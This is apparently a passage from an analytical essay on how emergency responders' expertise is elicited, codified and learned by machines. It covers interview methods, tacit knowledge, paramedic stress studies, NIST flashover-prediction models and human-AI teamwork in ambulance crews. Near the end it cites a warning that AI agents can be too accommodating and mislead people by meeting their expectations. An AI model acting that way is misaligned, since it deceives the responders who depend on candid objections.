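Researchers can record experts at work with head-mounted cameras, then interview them about the footage. White (2018), in *Getting inside the expert head*, used first-person video and eye tracking to help four experienced trauma team leaders recall their thinking during real resuscitations. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues had done something similar with fire commanders. The footage shows the order of events and where the expert was looking, so the expert has less to remember. But a person can look at a monitor without taking in the reading, and experts still explain their thinking only afterwards. Simulations let researchers stage a rare emergency and put several experts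 through the same one, but they lack the real smells, heat and danger.

Some methods focus on how experts organise what they know. To make a concept map, an expert writes down the important ideas and joins them with labelled lines. For example, a line labelled "suggests" might connect "spongy roof" to "fire below". In a repertory grid, the interviewer presents three cases at a time and asks how two of them are alike and how the third differs. An officer might say that two fires were "hidden" and the third "open", which reveals a distinction that matters to him. Klein and MacGregor warn that the method can force tidy opposites on people, since someone may see the opposite of "ambiguous" as "things I understand" rather than "unambiguous". These techniques suit knowledge that is fairly stable, but they reveal less about what an expert notices first when a situation is changing.

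Researchers can also work backwards from recorded behaviour without asking for any explanation. In the lens model, they collect an expert's judgements on many cases and find the weights that best predict them. Suppose call handlers rate how likely a patient is to be in cardiac arrest. The model might take the form

*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

where *J* is the handler's rating, the *x* terms are cues such as the caller's description of the breathing, and the *w* terms are the weights the handler appears to give them. This can reveal a cue that handlers use without knowing it. However, it can only find cues that somebody has recorded. If a handler reacts to the sound of a gasp and the data contain only typed notes, the model will attribute the rating to something else. Klein and MacGregor add that a model can predict a person's judgements well without working in the way the person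 thinks.

### How much experts leave out

The clearest measurements come from surgery, where researchers can check an expert's description against a list of steps. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the surgeons' unaided recall. The difference was about as large when the surgeons recalled the procedure during a simulation. This suggests that acting out a task does not by itself bring back what experts omit, and that the questions asked in cognitive task analysis account for much of the improvement.

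That 70 per cent is a relative gain, so if unaided recall yielded 50 of 100 steps, cognitive task analysis would yield about 85. Surgeons also leave things out when they teach. Three who taught colonoscopy in the usual way described only 50, 30 and 26 per cent of the steps, and between 25 and 43 per cent of the decisions. Prompting recovers some of what is missing. In a procedure of 46 steps, surgeons named 20 on average without prompts and 31 with them, which still left out about a third.

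These percentages depend on the list. If researchers build it by interviewing experts, it leaves out any step that nobody mentions, so the real omissions are larger than the figures suggest. Interviewing several experts reduces the problem, since they are unlikely to forget exactly the same steps. The figures do not transfer directly to firefighting, because a fire lacks the fairly fixed sequence of an operation. Researchers would need a complete list of a commander's cues to calculate what percentage an interview has captured.

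A second source of error is the analyst. Two analysts who share a theory can make the same mistake, so the close agreement between coders in the wildland and head-camera studies is only partly reassuring. Klein and MacGregor designed their questions partly around the recognition-primed model, so interviews that use those questions do not test the model independently. The findings would be more convincing if analysts with a different theory coded the same transcripts and reached similar results.

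### Interviews by peers and language models

Good interviews take skill and time, and the analysis takes longer. Klein's team needed three to seven hours to code a single incident. One response is to train experts to interview each other. *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes how three psychologists trained 25 engineers who worked with petroleum additives to interview their expert colleagues. The engineers considered the results highly credible. A peer understands the jargon and knows which answers are evasive, but may not ask about things they both take for granted.

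A language model can draft a timeline from an interview transcript in minutes, and it can also conduct the interview. To validate its analysis, researchers would give the same transcripts to the model and to trained analysts working separately, then compare the cues and decision points each found. Validating the model as an interviewer is harder. Experts would have to discuss comparable incidents with the model and with a skilled human interviewer. Researchers would then need video or other records to check which interview produced more correct detail, because a fluent summary or an expert's enjoyment of the conversation would not show this.

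In the factory fire, the force of the flames made the captain suspect that plastics or similar materials were burning, although he did not see the black smoke they usually give off. A language model trained on many descriptions of burning plastics could easily add black smoke to its summary of the interview, and a designer might then build the wrong cue into a warning. A model that conducted the interview could introduce the same error by asking how black the smoke was. One safeguard is to link every cue in the summary to the words in the transcript that support it, so that the officer or an analyst can check them.

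### From interviews to training and design

Klein and MacGregor describe several products of these interviews, the most practical of which is an inventory of critical cues. They used interviews with paramedics to compile the signs by which experienced crews recognise a heart attack, including some that appear before the standard symptoms. These signs became the basis for a training video, a promising use because video can show a patient's appearance in a way that a written list cannot. To find out whether the video helps trainees recognise more heart attacks, researchers would have to compare trainees who watch it with trainees who take the ordinary course.

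Hospital researchers have also turned interviews into a decision tool for treating children with blunt abdominal injuries. Trauma News reports that the tool divides the work into four phases, from the ambulance journey to the end of the first hour in hospital, and lists the key decisions and common pitfalls at each step. A national sample of experts then reviewed and approved the tool, which suggests that the views of the experts first interviewed were not unusual. A survey of experts cannot show, however, whether children receive better care with the tool.

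Klein and MacGregor suggest planning a decision aid by asking which parts of the task experts do badly, where they run short of time and what information they wish they had. An aid is most worthwhile for parts of the task that are critical, hard for people and technically possible to improve. In a fast-moving fire, helping an officer understand the situation even slightly sooner could matter a great deal.

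Interviews sometimes lead to a decision not to build a system. One organisation was considering an expert system, software that imitates a specialist's reasoning, to do the work of its data analysts. It abandoned the project after reading short case studies of what the analysts did. Klein and MacGregor count this as a success for the method, and it may have been, but they do not establish that the system would have failed.

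### Could the experts be inventing their explanations?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know what influenced their behaviour and give a plausible explanation instead. Their evidence came from laboratory experiments in which subjects were largely unaware of how certain stimuli affected them. An officer who explains a decision months later might also be giving a plausible explanation without knowing what influenced it. Other psychologists, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, replied that people can report their thoughts accurately under some conditions, particularly when they recall a specific event without speculating about their motives.

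Klein and colleagues asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, instead of simply asking why they had done something. When the interviewers suggested options the officers might have considered, the officers insisted that they had not considered them. This makes it less likely that the officers were just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

Interviewing experts about past incidents does not rule out honest mistakes. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that vivid events come to mind more easily than ordinary ones, so the incidents experts choose may give a distorted picture of their work. They also cite research in which people given a framework to aid recall overestimated how complete it was. A thorough interview guide could therefore make both the expert and the interviewer too confident that nothing is missing.

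A designer can get around part of this problem by separating what an officer says about his own mind from what he says about the fire. Nobody can now check whether the officer at the factory really began to worry after 30 seconds. But researchers can use footage of other fires to check whether smoke turns whitish within a minute when water reaches the seat of the fire. If it does, a warning based on that change could be useful even if the officer pieced together his memory afterwards. Conversely, a sincere and detailed account can be misleading. The physician who felt his patients' tongues for signs of typhoid could have given such an account, but his predictions came true because his hands were spreading the disease, and a machine that copied him could have spread it too.

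## How much of this expertise can be written down or learned by a machine?

Careful interviews recover much of what experts leave unsaid, but some knowledge stays out of reach however good the questions are. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks this is because "tacit" covers three different kinds of knowledge. He came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. They needed contact with people who already knew how, so he compared the process to learning a language rather than collecting facts. Yet much of what they learned this way was easy to state, and nobody had thought to mention it.

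### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins calls this unmentioned knowledge relational. People could state it but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or do not realise that someone else needs it. A factory worker may know that there are acetylene cylinders at the back of the yard, while the crew driving to the fire does not.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. A firefighter uses it to feel that a roof is about to give way.

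Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its sense of what is appropriate. For example, one of the officers Klein and colleagues interviewed was checking houses near a gas leak when he came to an empty one. He could break in or look for the owners or a key. He decided not to break in because he worried that people saw firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

Collins believes that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He counts building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit. A device that reliably detected weak roofs would therefore make that knowledge explicit, even if no firefighter could describe how a weak roof feels. He doesn't rule out that somebody will one day explain collective knowledge too, but he doubts that small improvements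 on what we know now will be enough.

Most tasks involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins concludes that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be takes collective knowledge. Similarly, a sensor might measure how far the roof sags, but whether a crew should stay on it also depends on whether anyone is trapped below and how much risk the fire service thinks reasonable. The three kinds also feel alike to a learner, who in each case needs contact with someone who has the knowledge. An expert who says "I can't explain it" could be drawing on any of them, and a designer has to find out which.

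The social theorist Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence concerns people interacting with each other and does not establish that any knowledge is collective. If norms are only what individuals have picked up from one another, a machine that observed enough of their interactions might learn them too, but observation would not be enough if people have to belong to a group to know its norms. The example of the officer at the empty house is consistent with both accounts.

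### Do experts follow rules?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, argued that experts do not follow rules. As *Intuitive interaction flow* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his view, beginners apply rules slowly and deliberately, and with practice their responses become immediate. Experts have learned, through their bodies as much as their minds, to respond to the whole situation rather than to apply the same rules faster, and making them think about rules can disrupt their performance. On this view, a program made of rules would resemble a beginner, however many rules it had.

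The economist Herbert Simon disagreed. He thought intuition was the recognition of familiar patterns, and that a machine could recognise patterns too.

The fireground study supports Dreyfus about rules. The difficulty in applying the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is telling when the roof is about to collapse. At the burning plastics factory, firefighters who went up to cut a hole in the roof reported that the back section felt spongy. An officer climbed up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to someone with little experience. He agreed, ordered everyone off and concluded that the fire was probably directly underneath. Klein and colleagues think that nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like, and that firefighters learn it only by walking on both solid and spongy roofs.

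Adding another rule replaces one difficulty with another. "Get off if the roof feels spongy" doesn't help anyone who can't tell a spongy roof from a solid one. "Get off if it sinks more than two centimetres" (an invented figure) is easier to apply, but it would have to hold for steel, timber and concrete roofs, old and new, and every exception would need another rule.

Klein and colleagues found no rule that a novice could safely follow, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. They put none of their 156 decision points in their category for decisions made by such context-free rules, but admitted that it was hard to distinguish following a rule from recognising a familiar situation, since both take the form "if *x*, then *y*". The result therefore depends partly on how strictly they defined a rule. They also described an explicit procedure that is close to a context-free rule, which is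 to call for a second alarm when all the available crews and equipment are in use. A novice could probably follow that, although at a fast-growing fire it might be too late by then.

However, the study does not favour Dreyfus over Simon. Klein and colleagues' explanation is that officers match what they see to learned patterns. If that is right, neither the officer nor a machine needs the rules.

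### The case for protocols

A written protocol can be useful even if it captures only part of what an expert knows, because stress may impair an expert's wider judgement more than their ability to carry out the listed steps. *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events* (LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues, 2012) found some evidence of this among 22 advanced care paramedics in Canada. The paramedics treated a sophisticated mannequin simulating a patient with chest pain, in a low-stress and a high-stress version of the scenario.

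*PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (Regehr and LeBlanc, 2017) describes how the researchers made the second version stressful by turning the monitor alarms up to full volume, keeping the radio chattering, and having an actor play the patient's distressed partner, who challenged what the paramedics were doing. The paramedics became more anxious, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose further than in the calm version.

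The researchers scored the videos with a checklist of specific actions and a rating of overall performance. The overall ratings were significantly lower under stress, but the checklist scores did not differ significantly. *Global Rating Scale for the Assessment of Paramedic Clinical Competence* helps explain how this could happen. Checklists may suit an isolated procedure, but they can easily miss other aspects of a paramedic's competence, such as non-technical skills and sensible variations in how the work is done. Under stress, the paramedics may have kept giving the right treatments while doing other parts of the job less well.

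This is the best evidence for protocols here, but it is limited. Nobody in the study worked without a protocol, so the steps may have held up because the paramedics had practised them so often, not because they were written down. With only 22 people, the study may also have been too small to detect a fall in checklist scores (*p* = 0.12).

Regehr and LeBlanc report a similar pattern among 113 police communicators, who answer emergency calls. After an emotionally intense simulated call, the communicators were slower and less accurate at a task that required them to report the style in which a word was printed and ignore the word itself. They were no worse at spelling common police words or using the alphabet code in which "a" is "alpha". The stressful call always came second, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

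People who know a procedure may still be unable to carry it out under stress. Calculating a drug dose is among the most codified tasks in emergency work. But in *Paramedic performance in calculating drug dosages following stressful scenarios*, 30 paramedics scored 58 per cent for accuracy in a quiet classroom and 43 per cent just after a challenging simulation. Neither their experience nor their level of training predicted how much their scores fell.

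These results are a good reason to give the arithmetic to a machine. A dose calculator needs the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength of the drug, and an angry relative at the scene does not affect its calculation. The paramedic still has to estimate the weight and notice if the answer is absurd.

A protocol can also be wrong for the case at hand. When one of Klein's officers reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver trapped inside, the standard procedure was to pry the car open with a hydraulic tool, and firefighters were already shouting for him to fetch the tool. He noticed that the roof supports had been severed, so the crew could push the roof off instead. He spent a few seconds imagining how they would lift and turn the driver, went through it at least once more, and gave the order. The rescue succeeded. A checklist would have helped a less experienced officer,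 but one that allowed no departures would have ruled out this rescue.

### When the knowledge is already on file

Relational knowledge should be the easiest kind to write down. British fire services have done this since the mid-2000s by keeping records of dangerous or complicated buildings, which list each building's layout, hazards, stored chemicals and contacts. Crews can open these records on a terminal in the fire engine.

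Twenty-three firefighters and officers in Merseyside, in north-west England, explained in interviews in 2022 why crews often do without site records. An officer on the way to a fire has to get dressed, check the route and brief the crew, which leaves too little time to open and read the records. Crews preferred to rely on their own knowledge of the area or to find someone who worked at the site. The more senior officers who take over at larger incidents arrive later and have more time to study the plans.

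The records were often poor. The firefighters described long passages in a single font and colour, padded with general advice on building construction that they had all learned in training. One had found acetylene cylinders at sites whose records showed no risks. The service had more than 6,000 records, and monthly targets encouraged staff to write up easy sites such as shops. The software sometimes froze during a visit, so staff took notes and typed them up at the station.

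All the interviewees were volunteers from one service, so their complaints may not be typical. But they point to a practical reason why codified knowledge goes unused. Somebody has to collect the one fact that matters, keep it current and put it where a busy officer will see it. A language model could cut a long record down to three hazards, which might help a great deal, but it could not add the cylinders that nobody had recorded.

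### Learning to predict flashover

A machine can also learn a pattern that nobody has put into words. Engineers give it many examples with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes. The examples can be sensor readings, such as a series of temperatures, which no expert has articulated. Zhou and colleagues hold that AI relies mainly on explicit, codified knowledge, and Xu and colleagues argue similarly. This is a fair description of older systems built from experts' rules, but it is less convincing for models trained on sensor readings.

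Flashover prediction is a good test of this argument because firefighters' lives depend on how they read the signs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a series of models that predict flashover from the temperatures that heat detectors record around a building. New Atlas' *Artificially intelligent system could warn firefighters of flashovers* explains that these detectors usually stop working at about 150 °C, long before flashover. Thomas Cleary, one of the engineers, told SecureWorld (2021) that the model uses the trend before a detector fails, and readings from the other detectors, to estimate whether flashover has occurred or is coming.

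Training such a model takes data from far more fires than anyone could practically start. For the first version, P-Flash, NIST simulated more than 5,000 fires in a three-bedroom house, varying details such as where the fire began. P-Flash was right 86 per cent of the time on simulated data. In a technical note, Tam, Wang and Peacock report accuracy of about 83 per cent for recognising a flashover under way and 81 per cent for predicting a future one when the detectors fail at 150 °C.

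P-Flash was trained on only one house. Wai Cheong Tam, a mechanical engineer at NIST, said that a change from four or five rooms to 13 or 14 could be "a nightmare for the model". To handle different layouts, his team introduced FlashNet in 2022. It works in two stages. The first treats the building as a network and learns how a fire in one place affects the others. The second predicts how the temperature at each sensor will change. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 types of building, with different floor plans, furniture and open or closed doors and windows.

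Another version, P-Flashv2, has also been through a test on data from full-scale fire experiments, which *Real time flashover prediction* reports.

| Model and test data | Accuracy 30 seconds ahead | Accuracy 60 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| P-Flashv2, simulated fires | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| P-Flashv2, full-scale experiments | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| FlashNet, simulated fires | 92.1% | |

P-Flashv2's performance fell by four or five percentage points between simulated fires and real experimental ones. That is encouraging, though an experiment is more controlled than a house fire where crews are breaking windows and spraying water. FlashNet was not tested on real fires before its release. In *AI may come to the rescue of future firefighters*, Tam told Innovations Report that his team would have to build and burn its own structures, with real sensors inside, before anyone could use the model at a fire.

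Accuracy alone does not determine whether an alarm would be useful. Suppose the software checks a building repeatedly, and flashover follows a share *p* of the checks. It catches a share *s* of those flashovers and correctly stays silent on a share *r* of the other checks. The share of its alarms that are real is then

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

With invented figures of *p* = 0.02 and *s* = *r* = 0.9, a thousand checks would produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Crews who had left a building for five false alarms might ignore the sixth alarm. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the software will then miss more flashovers. To judge the trade-off, a fire service would need to know the rates of false alarms and missed flashovers at real fires, as well as the overall accuracy.

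Even so, these models are strong evidence for Simon's side, because no firefighter had to explain what an approaching flashover looks like. The models also don't have to rely on the cues firefighters use, since they can work from readings in rooms that no one has entered.

The model still depends on explicit knowledge, because the simulator it learns from calculates how heat and smoke move using equations that scientists wrote down. The model can only learn from the kinds of fire those equations can produce.

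Another approach starts from the cues firefighters look for. Yun, Bustos and Lu (2018), in *Predicting Rapid Fire Growth (Flashover) Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used video from a firefighter's body camera. Their software brightened very dark images of smoke and flame and tracked changes in the area each covered. In preliminary tests it predicted a flashover as early as 55 seconds ahead, but the researchers had few videos to train it on. The result is an early sign that a machine can use such visual cues, but it doesn't show how well one could do so now.

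### Triage and language models

When a machine is trained to predict flashovers, its predictions can be checked against whether a flashover happened. Triage often has no right answer to train on, because two good medics may disagree about whether to treat the most badly injured casualty first or someone more likely to survive, and nobody can replay the incident to see who was right.

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to work on such decisions, starting with medical triage in the field. Researchers identify attributes that affect how trusted people decide, measure them in particular individuals, and try to build algorithms that decide in a similar way. Evaluators then review decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm made them, and say whether they would be willing to delegate to that decision-maker.

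This is a reasonable way to study a decision with no agreed answer, and it makes values explicit so that a medical service can debate them. But it measures whether people trust the algorithm, not whether more patients survive, and evaluators may trust an algorithm that makes the same mistakes they do. It also relies on scenarios that researchers wrote in advance, and experts may decide differently when faced with real casualties.

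Tests that give language models written emergencies have a related problem, because the person who writes the scenario has already done part of the expert's work. If a scenario mentions that the rear section of a factory roof feels spongy, a model that recommends pulling the crew back has made a sensible decision, but the writer has already picked out the warning sign. Similarly, "the patient is gasping occasionally" is much easier to interpret than a caller who insists that her husband is breathing. High marks on such tests are evidence of what a model can do once a person has noticed the right things.

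A harder test would use the original recordings. Some current models accept sound and images, so researchers could play them the emergency call or show them footage from a firefighter's helmet, stop at the moment of decision and ask what to do next. The incidents should be recent and unpublished, since the official report of a famous fire may be in a model's training data. Researchers would then compare the model's answers with what the crews later found and with the answers of experts given the same recordings. The recordings would still leave out the heat and the feel of the roof.

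### What more data or better models could fix

**Missing sensor data** is mainly a hardware problem, because training on more of the existing data cannot supply a cue that no instrument records. A better model can infer more from the readings it has, as P-Flash does after a detector fails, but it is still estimating temperatures that nobody measured. Tougher detectors would help more, and in a building with no connected detectors the model has no readings to use. Better sensors may also make somatic knowledge learnable. If engineers could measure how roofs move under a firefighter's weight, and knew which of those roofs later failed, they could train a model to recognise a weak one.

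How rare an event is depends partly on whose experience is counted. The fire at the oil pumping station was new to six small-town fire companies, but not to the consultants who came to help. Fire services that pooled their records could give a model more examples of such fires than any one commander will see. Simulation can add thousands of flashovers without a real fire, but it includes only what engineers think to put in. A simulator that left out the cladding at Grenfell would have shown the flames staying inside the flat, however many times it was run. Better models may generalise further from the examples they have, as FlashNet does across floor plans, but checking this for a truly new kind of fire requires some data from one.

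Matching an ambulance service's calls to what the crews found may not fix poor outcome records, because the crews' notes may be wrong. After a stressful scenario, paramedics in LeBlanc and colleagues' study wrote down more things that had not happened than they did after a calm one. A model trained on such notes would learn from the false entries, which might be more common in the emergencies where help matters most. Video or monitor data could correct some of these errors.

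A successful intervention can also hide the outcome it prevented. If a flashover alarm sounds and the crew cools the room in time, no flashover occurs, and the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Collecting more records of this kind would not solve the problem. Researchers would also have to record what the crew did, and use experiments or simulations to estimate what would have happened if the crew had not acted.

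More data is least likely to help with norms. A model trained on thousands of past decisions could predict quite well when officers in a particular city break into empty houses, and if Turner is right, there may be nothing more to learn about the norm. But predicting what officers usually do doesn't determine what they should do, particularly after a complaint or a death has made a service reconsider. People in the service have to decide that, and once they have, their new policy is more useful to the model than the old data.

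Crews also settle some norms among themselves, such as whose judgement to trust. At one apartment fire, Klein's team found, the commander accepted his crews' judgement that it was too dangerous to stay and did not go to look for himself. At the plastics factory, a captain reported from the roof that the fire at the back was getting out of control. He was not used to working with that commander and felt that his warning was given little weight, so he had to climb down and repeat it face to face.

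## How do response teams coordinate, and what changes when a machine joins?

Partners who know each other well often need hardly any words to coordinate, unlike the captain and the commander at the plastics factory. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, and several described how two partners divide a call.

Typically one partner examines and treats the patient while the other talks to the family and takes down personal details. Regular partners develop their own signals. An emergency medical technician (EMT) has less training than a paramedic, so when the two work together, the EMT has to anticipate treatments that only the paramedic is allowed to give. Otherwise, as one clinician put it, the EMT ends up "trailing behind while they're 10 steps ahead".

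### Shared mental models

The psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas argued that teammates in a stressful, changing situation must predict what the others will do and need. *Teamwork on Patrol*, a study of police training, describes their view that people do this using a shared mental model, a common understanding of roles, tasks and likely events that lets teammates coordinate with few words.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, divides a team's shared understanding into models of the task, the equipment, the team and the interaction. Two people treating a cardiac arrest share a model of the task if both know that chest compressions must not stop for long. They share a model of the equipment if both know to take their hands off the patient while the defibrillator checks the heart rhythm. Their model of the team might include that one of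 them tires quickly, and their model of the interaction covers who takes over when that happens.

Common training supplies much of this, so strangers can work together from the first call. One paramedic also advised new partners to tell each other early in the shift how they like to do things. After a few minutes of this, they need to say less later, when there is no time to talk.

Data from the London Ambulance Service suggest that changing partners can help ambulance crews, so keeping the same two people together may not be best. *Distributed team processes in healthcare services*, a review, reports Akşin and colleagues' finding that having worked with more partners improved performance when crews picked up patients, a process with few standard steps. When crews handed patients over at hospital, it helped only those who already had enough experience of their own. The benefit was greater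 when the service was busy. The review presents this as evidence for shared mental models, although the researchers measured time rather than understanding. People who have worked with many partners may simply have learned more ways of doing the job.

### Knowledge spread across people and things

Some of what a crew knows is in the objects around it rather than in either partner's head. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship, where one sailor reads the bearing of a landmark, another writes it down and a third draws it as a line on the chart. The ship's position is where the lines from different landmarks cross. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, meaning thinking that people do together with their tools and surroundings. In a patient's living room, the crew's understanding of the case likewise depends on the pill bottles on the table, the trace on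 the monitor and what the daughter told the EMT in the hall.

Information can therefore go missing between people who are each doing their own job well. Nineteen of the 25 clinicians told Hou and colleagues that information becomes less accurate as it passes from the caller to the crew, which they likened to the children's game of telephone. A panicking caller describes the problem wrongly. The dispatch system then categorizes it, and one city's system labels both a hurt toe and an amputation "injury major". The crew may hear over the radio that a patient is unresponsive seconds before the written notes mention seizures. One clinician had often responded to calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. At the hospital, the crew has to repeat from memory everything that has happened, sometimes to staff who are not listening.

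Crews have learned to assess every patient afresh, whatever the dispatcher told them. Hou and colleagues did not interview call handlers, who might explain the same failures differently. *Improving an Interprofessional Shared Mental Model and Mutual Understanding* describes a similar problem in cardiac arrest care, where dispatchers, bystanders, ambulance crews and hospital teams often work with little connection to each other. Software that passed on the caller's own words along with the dispatch category might help. Some services already use AI to interpret what callers say, though one EMT complained that it asks only basic questions.

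### What the clinicians expected of AI

Hou and colleagues interviewed people from municipal, private and volunteer services in June and July 2025, by video or in person. Each interview lasted between 22 and 63 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). They found no new themes after the twentieth interview. The lead researcher had worked in emergency medical services, which helped in asking good follow-up questions but also made it easier to share the participants' assumptions.

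The sample is inexperienced for a study of expertise. Twelve of the 25 participants were basic EMTs, who averaged less than two and a half years of service, and four were advanced EMTs, who averaged five years. The nine paramedics averaged 14 years.

Most participants had used AI for learning or writing, for example to invent practice patients, and six had used it for work tasks such as reports. Participants rarely used it during a call, so their concerns are mainly predictions about hypothetical systems. Hou and colleagues sort these concerns into five groups.

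| Concern about AI | What participants raised, and how many of the 25 raised it |
|---|---|
| Law and privacy | Handling of patient data (13), liability (9), data security (7) |
| Technical integrity | Inaccurate or invented output (19), mistakes in data entry (10), bias (9), errors made worse by poor data (7), lost connections and breakdowns (7) |
| Human-centric limits | No human judgement, empathy or feel for the scene (13) |
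| Autonomy and expertise | Loss of control over decisions (11), overreliance and loss of skill (9), surveillance (2) |
| Workflow friction | Extra mental load and disrupted attention (15), too slow to use (4), distraction from the patient (2) |

The counts show only who brought a subject up in conversation. Two people mentioned surveillance, but the other 23 may also object to it. One participant pointed out that doctors learned the classic signs of a heart attack by studying men, so software trained on that knowledge could miss heart attacks in women. A paramedic feared that AI would do all the thinking and leave crews as "bodies that move other bodies around".

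### Should AI go quiet in an emergency?

Hou and colleagues draw five design principles from the interviews:

- Support distributed cognition without centralising it. Both partners should see the same trends in the patient's vital signs, and the radio and phone should remain separate channels.
- Support perception, understanding and anticipation. Spoken output leaves the crew's eyes and hands free, and a suggested diagnosis should come with the findings behind it and a measure of confidence.
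- Preserve professional autonomy. The software advises, gives its reasons and lets the clinician overrule it. It offers more guidance on minor calls, as training, and less as the clinician gains experience.
- Adapt to how much attention the crew can spare at each stage of a call.
- Plan for poor connections and breakdowns. The main functions should work offline, and advice on drug doses should be more than 99.9 per cent accurate.

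The principle about attention leads to the unusual proposal that AI should interact with the crew less as a case becomes more urgent. During a cardiac arrest or major trauma, the software would collect data without requiring their input. With a moderately ill patient, it would help if asked, and only on a minor call would it offer suggestions unprompted. It could estimate the urgency from the type of call, the vital signs and the scene.

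The best reason for this is that crews have little attention left when a patient is dying, and nearly all their devices already need their eyes and hands. However, the interviews give the proposal less support than Hou and colleagues suggest. They say that clinicians rarely wanted AI during assessment and treatment at the scene, yet every use the clinicians proposed except report writing applies to those stages, including checking a drug before the crew gives it and helping to interpret a heart trace. Participants might not want the same help from a real AI, though, because the researchers had asked them to imagine one that was always right.

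The proposal also conflicts with another of the study's recommendations, that software should point out what a crew has overlooked when tunnel vision is likely. Tunnel vision is most likely in the urgent cases where the software would be silent. A system that judged urgency by the type of call could also start making suggestions to a crew whose patient was reported to have abdominal pain but was in cardiac arrest. It might be better to hold back suggestions the crew would have to weigh, but allow a few critical warnings they can check at a glance, such as an empty oxygen cylinder or a dose ten times too high.

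A crew also needs to know when the software has muted itself. Otherwise, they may think it has found nothing wrong.

### What a machine teammate would have to do

Gary Klein, who led the fireground study, and several colleagues had earlier argued against making automation barely noticeable. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) start from what they call the Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement among people working together to pursue shared goals, correct misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. A machine teammate would have to meet similar expectations.

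A machine that joins a response team has to be predictable. A crew can plan around a drone that always hovers when it loses its signal, but not around one that sometimes hovers and sometimes flies home, even if each choice is sensible. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its users can become harder for them to predict.

People must also be able to direct the machine as priorities change. One way is through policies, which are explicit limits that an operator can adjust without reprogramming the machine. For example, an incident commander might bar drones from the airspace where a rescue helicopter is about to land.

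A machine should show its state and planned actions. Airline pilots have sometimes been baffled by what their flight computers were doing, why, and what they would do next. Automation can also compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who find out only when the automation reaches its limit and they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A ventilator that kept raising its pressure to get air into a failing lung, without alerting the paramedic, could leave them just as unprepared.

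The machine must help maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that teammates share and keep correcting. A shared screen is not always enough. At an army exercise, an important event appeared on a large display, but the brigade commander still called a staff member to make sure they had noticed it. The suggestion that both ambulance partners should see the same trends has the same problem, since neither can tell from the display whether the other has looked.

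The other six challenges are to model what teammates are trying to do, interpret their signals, negotiate goals, plan jointly, help manage attention and limit the effort of coordinating. Managing attention is difficult because an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late.

In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the Basic Compact. They imagined that future machine teammates would be more like a young child or a novice. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that newer AI agents can plan, explain themselves and keep up a long exchange, which would meet some of the challenges. But a fluent explanation may not accurately describe what the software is about to do. Lou and colleagues also warn that these agents can be too accommodating and mislead people by meeting their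 expectations. Emergency teams need colleagues who object, as Secrett did at Grenfell when he helped his incident commander by advising against the jet of water.

### An alert that reaches only one partner

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) describe a breakdown they have seen in many kinds of teamwork. An invented ambulance call shows how a machine could cause it.

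Ana, a paramedic, and Ben, an EMT, are treating a man with stomach pain in a second-floor flat. Software connected to the monitor detects a slow fall in his blood pressure, and a warning of possible internal bleeding sounds in Ana's earpiece. Ben is in the hall writing down the man's medicines. He hears nothing, because the software sends such warnings only to the senior clinician. The misunderstanding then develops in four steps:

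1. Ana believes that Ben has heard the warning.
2. Ben has not heard it and does not know there was one.
3. He therefore asks no questions about it.
4. Ana takes his lack of questions as a sign that he knows.

Ana asks whether Ben is ready to move the patient, meaning that they must carry him down immediately. Ben thinks the patient is stable and helps him to his feet. The patient's blood pressure drops further, and he collapses on the stairs.

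Both partners acted sensibly on what they knew. Without the software, Ana might have noticed the falling numbers later, but she would probably have said something aloud, and Ben would have heard. With the earpiece, she got the information sooner but didn't say it aloud, so Ben missed it.

The software's log would show that it had delivered the alert, but delivery is little evidence of what the crew understood. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues explain that a person has to attend to a message, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. It is risky to assume that a message has been read because it was sent, though someone who acts on it correctly has probably understood it.

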